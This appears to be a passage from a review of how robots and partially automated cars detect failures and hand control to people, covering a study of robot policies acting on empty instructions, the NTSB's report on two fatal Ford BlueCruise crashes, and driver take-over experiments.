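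Park and colleagues also use conformal prediction, but they set the alarm threshold using successful attempts. This limits how often a successful attempt triggers an alarm, but does not guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of failures. As with the warning light for wet glasses, false alarms make up a larger share of the warnings when failures are rare. With a 15% limit, for example, a robot that succeeded in 95 of 100 attempts might give its owner 14 false alarms and at most 5 correct ones.

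The alarm also tends to come at about the time the failure begins. This may be early enough for the arm to stop or loosen its grip, but it is seldom early enough for a person to take over. A stricter limit on false alarms delays the alarm further.

### Robots that start without being asked

All these methods assume that the robot does nothing until it has a task. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption in simulation on six checkpoints (saved versions of trained policies) from five model families. The simulated kitchen offered ten tasks, such as opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and turning on the stove. Every checkpoint ran from the same 200 starting arrangements, and only the instruction changed. A robot counted as holding still if its arm stayed within 5 centimetres of its starting position, touched nothing and completed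 no task.

When the instruction was empty, all six checkpoints started moving in all 200 episodes. Five of them often went on to complete a task that nobody had requested:

| Checkpoint | Completed the requested task | Completed some task on an empty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 96.0% | 43.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, the researchers' version | 92.5% | 63.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% |
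| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% |

SmolVLA was the exception, but it did not stay still either. It touched the stove first in 198 of the 200 episodes and then rarely finished anything, perhaps only because it was the least capable of the six models.

Each checkpoint fell back on one or two tasks. π0.5 usually put the bowl on the plate. The researchers' own GR00T version most often put a wine bottle on a rack or turned on the stove, which it did 45 times in 200. The instructions "do something" and "xxx" produced much the same behaviour as no instruction.

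Jang's team then gave the two GR00T checkpoints instructions that no robot could follow in that kitchen, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Both checkpoints moved the robot in every episode, and they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of episodes. When the team asked for a different task that was possible in the same scene, the checkpoints completed it 92% and 96% of the time. The instruction given to these two policies therefore determined which task the robot performed, but not whether it started one.

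These policies produce a movement for every input because developers train them to imitate demonstrations, all of which begin with an instruction and end when the task is complete. Some developers also delete the moments when the robot is stationary. The policy therefore never sees an example in which the right response is to wait. Standard tests don't reveal this problem because they count only how often the robot completes the task chosen for that episode. With an empty instruction, one GR00T checkpoint happened to complete the chosen task in 6.5% of episodes, which makes it look almost inactive, but it completed one of the ten tasks in 63% of episodes.

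Jang and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was to put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction. It did not stop any of the six checkpoints and increased the number of unrequested tasks in three of them. SmolVLA's success on real instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%. The policies apparently treated the sentence as part of the task description.

The second remedy was a gate that compares the first movements the policy produces for the given instruction with those it produces for an empty one. If the difference is no larger than the policy's ordinary random variation, the gate holds the arm still. It worked for five checkpoints, stopping the arm on at least 96% of empty or meaningless instructions and wrongly blocking at most 5% of real ones. But with π0.5 it blocked 22% of real instructions and let through 34% of instructions that read "xxx". A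 developer would therefore have to test the gate on every new version of a policy.

Finally, the researchers retrained a GR00T checkpoint after replacing 15% of its instructions with blank or meaningless ones and making holding still the correct response to them. They did this three times from different random starting points. None of the three policies completed a task in 1,800 episodes with empty or meaningless instructions, and they almost never touched anything. But only one reliably kept its arm in place, while the other two often let it drift by more than 5 centimetres. The policies had learned to recognise sentences that don't look like tasks, but not tasks that are impossible. When an instruction named an object that wasn't there, such as a banana, all three always started moving and completed some other task in 66 to 70% of episodes.

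The percentages probably do not carry over to homes. They come from one simulated kitchen and policies tuned to a few sets of tasks, and the study used no physical robot and did not measure harm. A commercial robot may also have separate software that keeps the policy off until the owner gives a command. HomeBody, the system that tidied an unfamiliar kitchen, has no vision-language-action policy.

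The cause is more likely to carry over, because any policy that learns only from completed tasks will lack examples of waiting unless its developers add them. Switching the policy off between commands keeps it from acting on an empty instruction, but not on a misheard one or on a sentence the microphone picks up from a conversation. The lack of such examples also matters for KnowNo, whose guarantee assumes that the robot does what the planner chose. If the planner forwards a request for a banana that isn't there, the robot may put away the wine instead. A system like Yuan's might catch this by predicting that the robot will put away the wine and choosing "none of the above", but nobody has tested it on such requests.

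### The cost of asking

When Yuan and colleagues compared the human effort that different methods required, they counted a question as one time step, the same as a single moment of guiding the arm. That is reasonable for a researcher sitting beside the robot, but it understates the effort for an owner who has to come in from the garden to answer. On the other hand, one of the methods requires a person to watch the robot constantly and decide when to step in, and they did not count the watching as effort.

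Whether a robot should ask for help depends on how much the question interrupts the person, how much harm a mistake would do and how often the person would be right. Suppose that a robot acting alone would choose correctly in 80 of 100 uncertain cases, that each mistake takes 10 units of its owner's effort, and that each question takes 1. If the owner answers correctly 98 times in 100, asking every time prevents 18 mistakes, which saves 180 units of effort and takes 100. If the owner is right only 85 times, asking prevents 5 mistakes and saves only 50 units, so the robot should stop asking. If each mistake takes 100 units, the robot should ask even the second owner, although it would be better to find someone who knows the answer.

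Asking someone who can't judge the answer also undermines KnowNo's guarantee. Suppose the robot's shortlist includes the right option in 80 of 100 cases, and the robot acts alone in 40 of these and asks for help in the other 40. If the person always recognises the right option, the robot succeeds in all 80. If the person guesses between two options, they get about 20 of the 40 right, and the robot succeeds in only about 60. Its software would report 80% either way, because the robot followed the same procedure.

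People may also answer less carefully when a robot asks questions often, just as they may start to ignore frequent warnings. Wan and colleagues write that a robot must ask early enough to prevent a failure but selectively enough to limit the effort of its helpers.

The robot also has to ask the right person. An owner knows which bowl they want but may not know whether the gripper can hold a wet one. A guest may know neither, and may not realise that a metal bowl can damage a microwave or start a fire. If nobody available can judge, the robot should leave the bowl on the counter.

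## Two fatal crashes with hands-free driving

In two crashes in early 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-Es that were steering themselves hit stationary vehicles on American highways, killing three people. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked. A robot that can't tell which bowl its owner wants can stop and wait for an answer, but a car at 75 mph travels 33 metres in every second that its driver spends working out what is wrong, and it may not alert the driver at all.

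The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs both crashes, largely from data the cars recorded.

### What BlueCruise leaves to the driver

BlueCruise is Ford's partial driving automation system. The car steers, brakes and accelerates using adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows behind slower traffic, and software that keeps the car in the middle of its lane. The driver remains responsible for watching the road, and has to spot hazards, realise when the car has missed one, and take over in time.

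In hands-free mode, drivers may let go of the wheel at up to 80 mph, but only on highways that Ford has designated, which total about 130,000 miles according to WardsAuto. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes. If the driver looks away from the road for five straight seconds, the car gives an alert, usually a message with a chime. If the driver still doesn't look back at the road, the alerts become more insistent, and eventually the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

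The Mach-E also has two collision-avoidance systems. Forward collision warning alerts the driver to a hazard ahead, and automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond. Drivers can switch off the emergency braking and still use BlueCruise, but neither of these drivers had switched it off.

### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

At 9:48 p.m., a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on a straight, lit stretch of Interstate 10 with little traffic. He was going about 75 mph, and the limit was 70. The center dashboard screen was giving him directions to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in his lane. Investigators could not establish why, but its driver's blood alcohol was probably about four times the Texas legal limit for driving. Another driver had just avoided the CR-V by changing lanes.

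The Honda was in clear view from about 400 metres away, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. The Ford alerted its driver twice for looking away, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact. Its camera system recorded where he looked during the last five seconds. The distances in the table are calculated from the Ford's speed.

| Seconds before impact | Distance to the Honda | Where the driver looked |
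|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | 167 to 120 m | Screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | 120 to 107 m | Road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | 107 to 53 m | Screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | 53 to 40 m | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | 40 to 7 m | Screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | 7 to 0 m | Road |

The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

The first of those three glances at the road was probably his last chance to stop, because by the second he no longer had time to brake. In a simulator study that the NTSB cites, drivers who had just looked away took 1.5 to 2 seconds on average to respond to a hazard. By a rough calculation, if he had recognised the Honda as soon as he looked up and had braked hard 1.5 seconds later, he would have stopped about 13 metres short of it. With a 2-second response, he would have hit it at less than 20 mph.

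The monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout these five seconds, with medium to high confidence. Ford's software timed only unbroken looks away from the road, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. Under that rule, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely, watching the road only 4% of the time without receiving an alert.

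Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates the safety of new cars, has a stricter test for its top ratings. The car must detect when a driver has looked away from the road for a total of 10 seconds within any 30, and the count resets only when the driver looks forward for 2 seconds. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds. That seems a little high, because most of the long look that triggered the first alert must have come before those 30 seconds began. The recorded data support a minimum of about 10 to 13 seconds, which still reaches the European limit. A system built to that standard might have alerted him again, unless he looked at the road for 2 seconds after the alert at 8 seconds, which the data don't rule out.

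### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was travelling at about 72 mph through roadworks on Interstate 95, where the limit was 45. A Toyota Prius had apparently broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Prius driver was standing beside the Elantra, whose driver was getting out. A third car, a Hyundai Genesis, swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers further on.

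This Ford saved more data than the one in San Antonio, including what its sensors detected:

| Seconds before impact | What the car recorded |
|---|---|
| 86 | Hands-free mode begins |
| 26 | Alert to the driver for looking away |
| 23 | Driver's eyes back on the road |
| 5 to 0 | Driver looking at the windscreen throughout |
| 2.0 to 1.8 | Moving vehicle 71 m ahead and to the right, probably the Genesis |
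| 1.6 to 0.6 | No vehicle ahead |
| 0.4 | Stationary vehicle 15 m ahead, confidence 0 out of 5 |
| 0.2 to 0 | Request for a collision warning, but not for emergency braking |

The collision killed both men. Investigators don't know whether the car ever sounded the warning, but it would have come too late to help.

The driver's recorded gaze was misleading. A still image from two seconds before the impact shows her holding a dark object that looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB put another driver in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone held there. Each time, the system recorded that he was looking at the windscreen. Its camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot capture anything between the top of the wheel and the road. Investigators could not examine her phone. Phone records show she was not calling or texting, but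 she could have been using another app.

She was also drunk. The NTSB estimated from a hospital test that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, above the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment, and a later test found cannabis. Ford's monitoring camera does not detect impairment or drowsiness. Ford has a separate system for drowsiness, but it relies on changes in how the driver steers, so it cannot work while the car is steering.

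### A limit that the car did not recognise

Neither car is known to have told its driver to take over because of what was on the road. The earlier alerts were about the drivers' eyes. In Philadelphia, the data show that BlueCruise gave no warning to resume control, so a driver relying on one would not have taken over before the crash. Between 1.6 and 0.6 seconds before the impact, the system registered no vehicle ahead, so it had no basis for a warning. Yet an image from the car's camera, taken one second before the impact, shows the Elantra about 30 metres away with what looks like a person beside it.

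When the sensors did register a stationary vehicle, the detection had a confidence of zero, and emergency braking required the maximum of 5. Ford's software kept the car going when confidence in an obstacle was low, whereas KnowNo has a household robot stop and ask its owner when a request is ambiguous and confidence is low.

Ford's reason was that radar often mistakes signs, bridges and other fixed objects for stopped vehicles, and sudden braking at highway speed can itself cause a crash. These objects far outnumber vehicles stopped in the lane, so even a low error rate could make most of the braking needless, as with the warning light for wet glasses. Ford's choice reduces needless braking but leaves the driver to deal with real emergencies.

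Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for a stationary vehicle when the car is travelling above 65 mph, even if the sensors detect one. Both cars were going faster than that, and the speed limit at the San Antonio crash site was itself above 65 mph. Emergency braking was still switched on, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect such systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake in conditions like these.

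The 65 mph limit differs from the failure to detect the Elantra because Ford knew about the limit in advance and the car always measures its own speed. Ford could have added a dashboard light that came on above 65 mph, although drivers would soon stop noticing a light that is on for most of every highway journey. It could also have capped hands-free driving at 65 mph, which would annoy drivers on a 70 mph road but would not require them to remember the limit.

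Everyday driving may even mislead owners about what BlueCruise can do. Ford's software classes a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never detected it moving. A car that brakes to a halt in front of the Ford is therefore not classed as stationary, so an owner can watch BlueCruise stop behind queueing traffic many times and reasonably conclude that it stops for stopped cars. That trust would lack what Lee and See call functional specificity.

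### Manuals, advertising and the dashboard

At the board's hearing in March 2026, one member said that Ford had communicated the weakness with stationary objects only in the owner's manual. That may overstate what the manual discloses. According to the final report, the manual says that the collision warning and emergency braking can detect stationary vehicles at speeds up to the car's maximum, but may not work as well in some conditions, such as at night when the vehicle ahead has no tail lights. It also tells drivers not to count on the cruise control to warn them of a crash or prevent one, but it doesn't specifically mention that above 65 mph the car won't slow down for a stationary vehicle.

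An owner who read the whole manual would therefore find clear instructions to keep watching the road, but would not learn that the car is least able to help with a stopped vehicle at the speeds where hands-free driving is most attractive. Most owners will know even less, because people seldom read manuals, as Malle and colleagues point out.

The dashboard had one symbol for hands-free driving and another for driving with hands on the wheel. The hands-free symbol meant that the road, the lane markings and the driver's gaze had met Ford's conditions. It did not indicate whether the car could handle what was in the lane ahead, although a driver could easily take it as a sign that the car was doing so.

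Advertising also came up at the hearing, and the NTSB suggests that marketing may add to drivers' misconceptions. It cites a survey of owners of partially automated cars from three manufacturers. Between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, although all the cars needed constant supervision. Owners who were more comfortable with this also reported doing more things other than driving. The survey does not separate the effect of advertising from the effects of the cars' design or the kind of person who buys each make.

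### Whether the drivers relied on the car too much

The board concluded that both drivers had over-relied on the automation. The evidence is stronger for San Antonio. That driver had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. He had received two alerts within half a minute and still kept looking back at the screen. Because his glances were recorded, the board could measure his reliance directly instead of inferring it from the crash alone. The record doesn't show what he believed about the car, though, and he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

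The investigators in Philadelphia could not interview the driver or find out how well she knew BlueCruise. They inferred overreliance partly from where she held the phone, which suggested she was trying to avoid alerts. But a drunk driver looking at a phone at 72 mph might well have hit the Elantra in a car with no automation. BlueCruise presumably made it easier for her to hold the phone on a curving road, but nobody can say how much difference that made. A sober driver might not have avoided harm either, since the Genesis driver, who was not reported to be impaired or distracted, missed the stopped cars and then crashed. The board thinks an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to react.

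The NTSB also states that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities was not a factor in either crash. That is hard to reconcile with its admission that it did not know how familiar the Philadelphia driver was with the system. The San Antonio driver may have known how to use BlueCruise and that he had to supervise it, but he could not have learned from the manual that at 75 mph the cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles.

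Drivers look at screens and phones in ordinary cars too, but the board cites several studies of everyday driving which found that they do so more, and for longer at a time, when the car is steering. Overreliance is therefore a plausible explanation for both crashes, though we can't tell from these studies what would have happened on either night without the automation. There is also little evidence that the automation makes up for the inattention. In 2024, an American insurers' safety institute compared older Nissan and BMW models and found that those with partial automation did not crash less often than those with only collision-avoidance features.

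Overtrust may not explain every crash of this kind. According to the preliminary report on a Tesla crash near Katy, Texas, in June 2026, the driver overrode the system. If the final report confirms this, the driver was not relying on the car to handle the situation, and a clearer account of its limits might have made no difference. In the BlueCruise crashes, by contrast, the cars recorded no braking, evasive steering or pressure on the accelerator from either driver in the last five seconds before each crash.

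Investigators can make this distinction only if the car has saved the data, and no federal rule required Ford to record what BlueCruise was doing. In San Antonio, the module that should have stored the sensor readings saved nothing from the crash, and the NTSB needed Ford's help to establish that BlueCruise was on. Ford learned of that crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. A company that learns of failures this way will be slow to discover its system's limits and to tell its customers about them.

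### Recommendations and replies

The board asked Ford to make its monitoring system add up short looks away from the road, recognise when a driver is looking at a phone, and alert drivers sooner. It also wants Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to control speed more tightly. Ford's cars have a feature that reads speed limits and adjusts the cruise control to match, but BlueCruise works without it, and drivers can set the feature to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. In the Philadelphia roadworks, it would have permitted 65 mph. The NTSB found that at 45 mph the car would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or to reduce the force of the crash.

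The other recommendations go to the federal government, because the United States has no performance standards for driver-monitoring systems and no guidelines for designing partial automation. The board wants the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, to require better monitoring and data recording from every manufacturer. It also wants the Department of Transportation to issue guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what each system can do. A new federal standard for emergency braking covers stationary vehicles at night and at highway speeds, and is due to apply to most new cars from September 2029.

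Ford told CNN, in a report carried by KTVZ, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Apart from the module that saved no data in San Antonio, this is consistent with the board's account, in which the cars mostly worked as Ford had designed them. But it is a weak defence of the design, because a cruise control that does not respond to stopped vehicles at 75 mph can work as designed and still depend on a driver who may not know about this limit. According to Shepardson, Ford also pointed out that one of the drivers was drunk and said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration". Newsday reports that prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and that the case had no trial date.

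NHTSA opened its own inquiry into BlueCruise in April 2024, after learning of the two crashes, and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. When the board announced its findings, the agency had three BlueCruise investigations pending and said it would review the recommendations. The two recommendations addressed to Ford cover only new vehicles. Unless Ford also updates the cars it has already sold, their owners will keep a monitoring system that a 0.2-second glance can reset.

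## Experiments on taking back control from an automated car

The NTSB could determine where the San Antonio driver was looking before he hit the Honda, but not what he expected his Ford to do. Researchers who stage an emergency can record where drivers look and then ask them what they expected the car to do. They have found that some drivers see an obstacle in time to avoid it but wait for the car to act.

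### When an expert system fails

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Esin Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to make decisions. When the system failed, people had to decide for themselves, and low situation awareness went with slower decisions. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept while the system was working.

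Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who chooses a route has to compare the alternatives, and will remember some of them if the first choice turns out badly. When a program chooses instead, the person watching may notice only which route it picked, and then has to start from scratch when the program fails.

One possible remedy is to automate only part of a task so that the person keeps making decisions. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored a range of such arrangements between fully manual and fully automatic control. Partial driving automation resembles these arrangements, but it leaves the driver the passive job of watching for hazards, with almost nothing to decide until one appears.

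### An obstacle after half an hour of good driving

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 Volvo employees on a Swedish test track. None of them worked on automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo SUV that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. The drivers could have glimpsed it from a bend more than 10 seconds earlier, but the car in front then hid it until about 3 seconds before they would reach it.

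In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 drivers that the car was designed to drive itself for the whole trip but asked them to supervise it anyway. More than a third took their eyes off the road for over 8 seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself, and only one driver steered before it did. The drivers' reliance on the car may have been reasonable, because it did what the researchers had said it could do.

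For the other 76 drivers, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. Sixteen of them had read a two-page manual about the car's limitations and their duty to supervise it. The remaining 60 had taken a half-hour class, usually some days earlier, which explained with videos that the car did not detect objects in the road and that they would have to brake or steer.

All 76 drivers also received reminders if they looked away too much. A researcher in the back seat watched video of the driver's face and triggered the reminders by fixed rules. The first reminder was a message on the dashboard, and later ones added a sound or slowed the car if the driver's attention did not improve. Half of those who had taken the class also had to keep their hands on the wheel. They got a message 5 seconds after taking their hands off and a sound after 10.

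| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Class | Eyes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes | Car | 3 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes and hands | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Class | Eyes and hands | Car | 5 of 15 |

The reminders kept drivers watching the road and, where the rule required it, holding the wheel. But 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) still crashed, all with their eyes on the obstacle. Nine of the 21 were required to keep their hands on the wheel, and seven of those nine had been holding it in the last 15 seconds.

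The 30 drivers with the hands-on-wheel rule had nine crashes, and the 30 trained drivers without it had seven. These groups are too small to show whether the rule made a modest difference. With nine crashes in one group, the other would have needed two or fewer for the difference to be statistically significant. Still, the crashes show that watching the road and holding the wheel are not enough to prevent a crash.

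### Seeing an obstacle and expecting the car to avoid it

One driver who hit the bag had been about to steer but did not "because I thought the car would steer away". Other drivers who crashed said the car had kept its lane and its distance well, and one said it had always braked for the car in front. This behavior is good evidence that the car can follow another vehicle, but little evidence that it will avoid a garbage bag. Owners who watch BlueCruise stop behind queueing traffic could easily make the same mistake.

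Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, went back to the recordings of the 76 drivers and timed their reactions. They grouped the drivers by how far they said they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. Forty-six reported high trust, 26 reported low trust, and four were in between. All 21 crashes were in the high-trust group.

High-trust and low-trust drivers both first looked surprised about 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle. But the typical low-trust driver began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching it, about 37 metres away, while the typical high-trust driver began 1.1 seconds before, about 21 metres away. About half of those who crashed never steered, a third never touched the wheel, and none braked. The hands-on-wheel rule did not make drivers steer earlier.

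Braking distance helps explain why waiting for the car to brake is so dangerous. At 70 km/h, a car that brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 24 metres to stop, so it could start braking as late as 1.2 seconds before the obstacle. A driver who expects it to brake can't be sure that it won't until that moment has passed. If the driver then takes 1 second to react, only 0.2 seconds, or 4 metres, remain. A driver who expects no help can start reacting when the obstacle comes into view, 3 seconds away, and after the same 1-second delay still has 39 metres in which to stop or steer.

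A camera that checks the driver's eyes can't distinguish these two drivers, because both are looking at the obstacle. A reminder to watch the road gives no new information to the first driver, who has already seen the obstacle but is wrong about what the car will do. The class addressed that belief, yet eight of the 30 trained drivers who met the bag still hit it. Victor and colleagues suggest that half an hour of smooth driving may override what people learned in class.

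Monitoring still has some value. According to an earlier analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the preceding half hour. Trust may partly explain their inattention, since a driver who expects the car to cope has less reason to look. A reminder can get drivers to look at the road without changing how much they trust the car.

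Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with predictive processing, a theory of perception that Engström, Bärgman and Nilsson (2018) apply to driving in *Great expectations*. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts sensory input and responds when a prediction is wrong. A driver who expects a clear road is therefore alarmed when an obstacle grows quickly in view. But someone who expects the car to brake at the last moment also expects the obstacle to grow for a while, so they become alarmed later.

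The theory fits the timings, but the experiments did not test it against alternatives, such as people failing to notice something unexpected right in front of them. The drivers also rated their trust after the event, when they already knew whether they had crashed. A few thought hitting the bag was probably harmless because it was only a test. Volvo employees may also trust a Volvo more than other drivers would.

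A more basic gap is that nobody met the obstacle while driving manually. Some attentive drivers might have hit a bag that appeared 3 seconds ahead even without automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, compared manual and partially automated driving, using hazards such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. With partial automation, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and came closer to a collision. Most of those driving manually acted before the hazard fully developed. So automation seems to delay the response, although we can't tell from this study how many of Victor's 21 drivers would have crashed anyway.

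### How long a take-over takes

Victor's drivers had to discover for themselves that they needed to intervene. In conditional automation, the car monitors the road while the driver is free to do something else, and it alerts the driver to take over when it reaches a limit. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of both kinds of automation. They defined take-over time as the interval between a request or a visible hazard and the driver's first intervention, such as braking or steering. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the means for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

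Many of the studies compared two conditions directly, which gives an idea of what lengthens the take-over:

| Comparison | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Doing a visual task hands-free, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| More time available, compared with less | +1.35 s |
| Second take-over, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
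| Request to take over, compared with no request | −0.58 s |

A handful of studies also suggest that drivers respond about 1.4 seconds faster when the request to take over includes a sound or vibration than when it is purely visual, and about 1.2 seconds slower when their eyes have been closed. Age had no clear effect. Practice speeds up the response, which is a reason to be careful with the averages. People in most of these studies took over several times in one session, whereas an emergency on a real motorway may be a driver's first in months.

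At 120 km/h, a car covers 100 metres in 3 seconds and 333 metres in 10. If the driver brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about 69 metres to stop. With 3 seconds' warning of a stopped vehicle, the driver would have to brake within about 0.9 seconds, much faster than the 2.72-second average in Zhang's analysis. With 10 seconds' warning, the driver has almost 8 seconds to respond. A driver with the average response time needs at least 160 metres, or 4.8 seconds' warning. Holding a phone raises this to roughly 204 metres, or 6.1 seconds.

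Many cars can't give that much warning, because they would have to recognise a stationary vehicle from more than 150 metres away. In Philadelphia, the Ford registered a stationary vehicle when it was 15 metres away. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors, or cars that warn one another about hazards, and they doubt that new kinds of alert would save much more time.

A slower take-over can also be a better one. Drivers who have more time use some of it to check the mirrors or settle into a driving position, which takes longer but may reduce the risk. Drivers who have little time may brake or swerve violently within a second, without knowing whether there is a car in the next lane. If researchers measured only the time until the driver first moved the wheel, the swerve would score better. To judge the quality of a take-over, they need to measure what happens afterwards, including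 how close the car comes to hitting something and how sharply it brakes or turns.

Average take-over times also don't show how long the slowest drivers need, and those drivers are the most likely to crash. Suppose nine drivers in ten take over in 2 seconds and the tenth needs 9. The average is 2.7 seconds, almost the same as in Zhang's analysis, but a 5-second warning would be too short for one driver in ten. The reported average may be even lower, because studies can't record a take-over time for someone who never responds before the crash. Leaving out the tenth driver would reduce the average to 2 seconds. Zhang and colleagues therefore caution against using their results to decide how much warning is safe.

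### Showing the driver how sure the car is

If drivers crash because they wrongly expect the car to cope, showing them when it is uncertain might correct that expectation before an emergency. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) tested a symbol that showed when the automation was uncertain, with people who used an automated car in a simulator while doing other tasks. When the automation failed, those who had seen the symbol kept a longer time to collision, which is the time left before impact if nothing changes. They also had better situation awareness, knew more about where the automation was fallible, and trusted it more, so in this study higher trust accompanied better handling of failures.

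In a 2013 study, Helldin and colleagues showed the car's confidence as seven bars on the dashboard. Drivers who saw the bars took over faster than those who didn't, even though they spent more time on other tasks. A good display should have both effects, because it shows drivers when they can relax and when they need to watch the road.

In the simulator study *Automation Transparency*, people saw a more detailed display with several levels of uncertainty and adjusted how much they watched the road to match the level shown. They understood the situation better before it became critical and took over more safely, but reading the display significantly increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks.

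All three studies had encouraging results with a display that correctly showed when the automation would struggle. A real car has to work this out from its own sensors, and it will miss some failures. If drivers have learned to relax whenever the display shows high confidence, they will be less prepared for those failures than they would be without the display.

Suppose drivers without a display are watching the road when 70 of every 100 failures begin, and miss the other 30. Suppose also that drivers with a display watch the road 95% of the time when it shows uncertainty and 40% of the time when it doesn't.

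| Failures the display signals, out of 100 | Missed despite the signal | Missed without a signal | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 40 | 2 | 36 | 38 |

The first display nearly halves the number of failures that drivers miss, but with the second, drivers miss more failures than they would with no display. With these figures, a display has to signal more than about 55% of failures to reduce the number missed. In Philadelphia, where the Ford recognised the Elantra too late, such a display would presumably have shown nothing wrong.

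### How attention changes with use

Many of Victor's drivers formed a strong belief about the car within half an hour, and one failure did not always correct it. For the 16 drivers who had read the manual, the car slowly drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive. Six of them did nothing during the 8 seconds or more that the car took to return. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. Victor and colleagues suggest that either the drivers' trust had already recovered, or seeing one kind of failure had not prepared them for another.

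Owners on public roads can go much longer without seeing a failure. Suppose a car model meets an obstacle it can't handle once every 20,000 kilometres on average, and each owner uses the automation for 1,000 kilometres a month. After six months, about three quarters of owners will not have seen it fail. Each month without a failure is some evidence that the system is reliable, so it is reasonable for their trust to grow, but most of that driving gives no evidence of how the car handles a stopped vehicle.

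Drivers can be inattentive from the time they start using automation. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* quotes users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, two systems that drivers must supervise. One recalled, "When I first used the car, I was just not paying attention". Another sometimes forgot to nudge the steering wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and switched the automation off.

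These recollections show that attention can lapse early or late, but not whether it usually declines over time. To find out, researchers would need to record where drivers look from the first trip onward and compare the same people on similar roads each week. They would also need to record the automation's failures, because a driver who recently had to brake for a stopped car may watch more closely for a while.

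Switching the automation off when a driver stops paying attention gives control to someone who has just shown that they are not ready for it. As a penalty, it may still make drivers more careful on later trips. In the moment, though, it would be safer for the car to slow down and keep steering until the driver responds.

### Whether automation prevents more crashes than it causes

Defenders of partial automation can accept all of this and still argue that it saves lives. People also look at their phones and drift out of their lane in ordinary cars, and a system that keeps its lane and distance for hours may prevent more crashes than failed take-overs cause. Victor and colleagues cite NHTSA as attributing as many as 94% of crashes to driver-related reasons, such as errors of recognition or decision. However, that figure doesn't show how many of those errors automation would prevent, and a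 driver's failure to take over in time could also count as a driver-related reason.

The test-track results can't settle the argument, because the researchers put every driver in an emergency. If an obstacle that the car can't handle appears once in a million kilometres and 28% of drivers hit it, there is one crash every 3.6 million kilometres. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many crashes the automation prevents over the same distance, which the researchers did not measure.

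Comparing crash rates with the automation on and off would be misleading, since drivers tend to use it on easier roads. Victor and colleagues cite Swedish figures of one crash with severe or fatal injuries per 39 million kilometres on all roads and one per 126 million on motorways. A system that had no effect on safety would therefore look about three times as safe as ordinary driving if people used it only on motorways.

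A fairer test would give otherwise identical cars to similar drivers and decide at random whose car has the automation. Both groups would keep forward collision warning and emergency braking, because drivers can have those without giving up the steering. The researchers would count every crash in both groups, whether or not the automation was on, so that the count includes crashes just after a handback.

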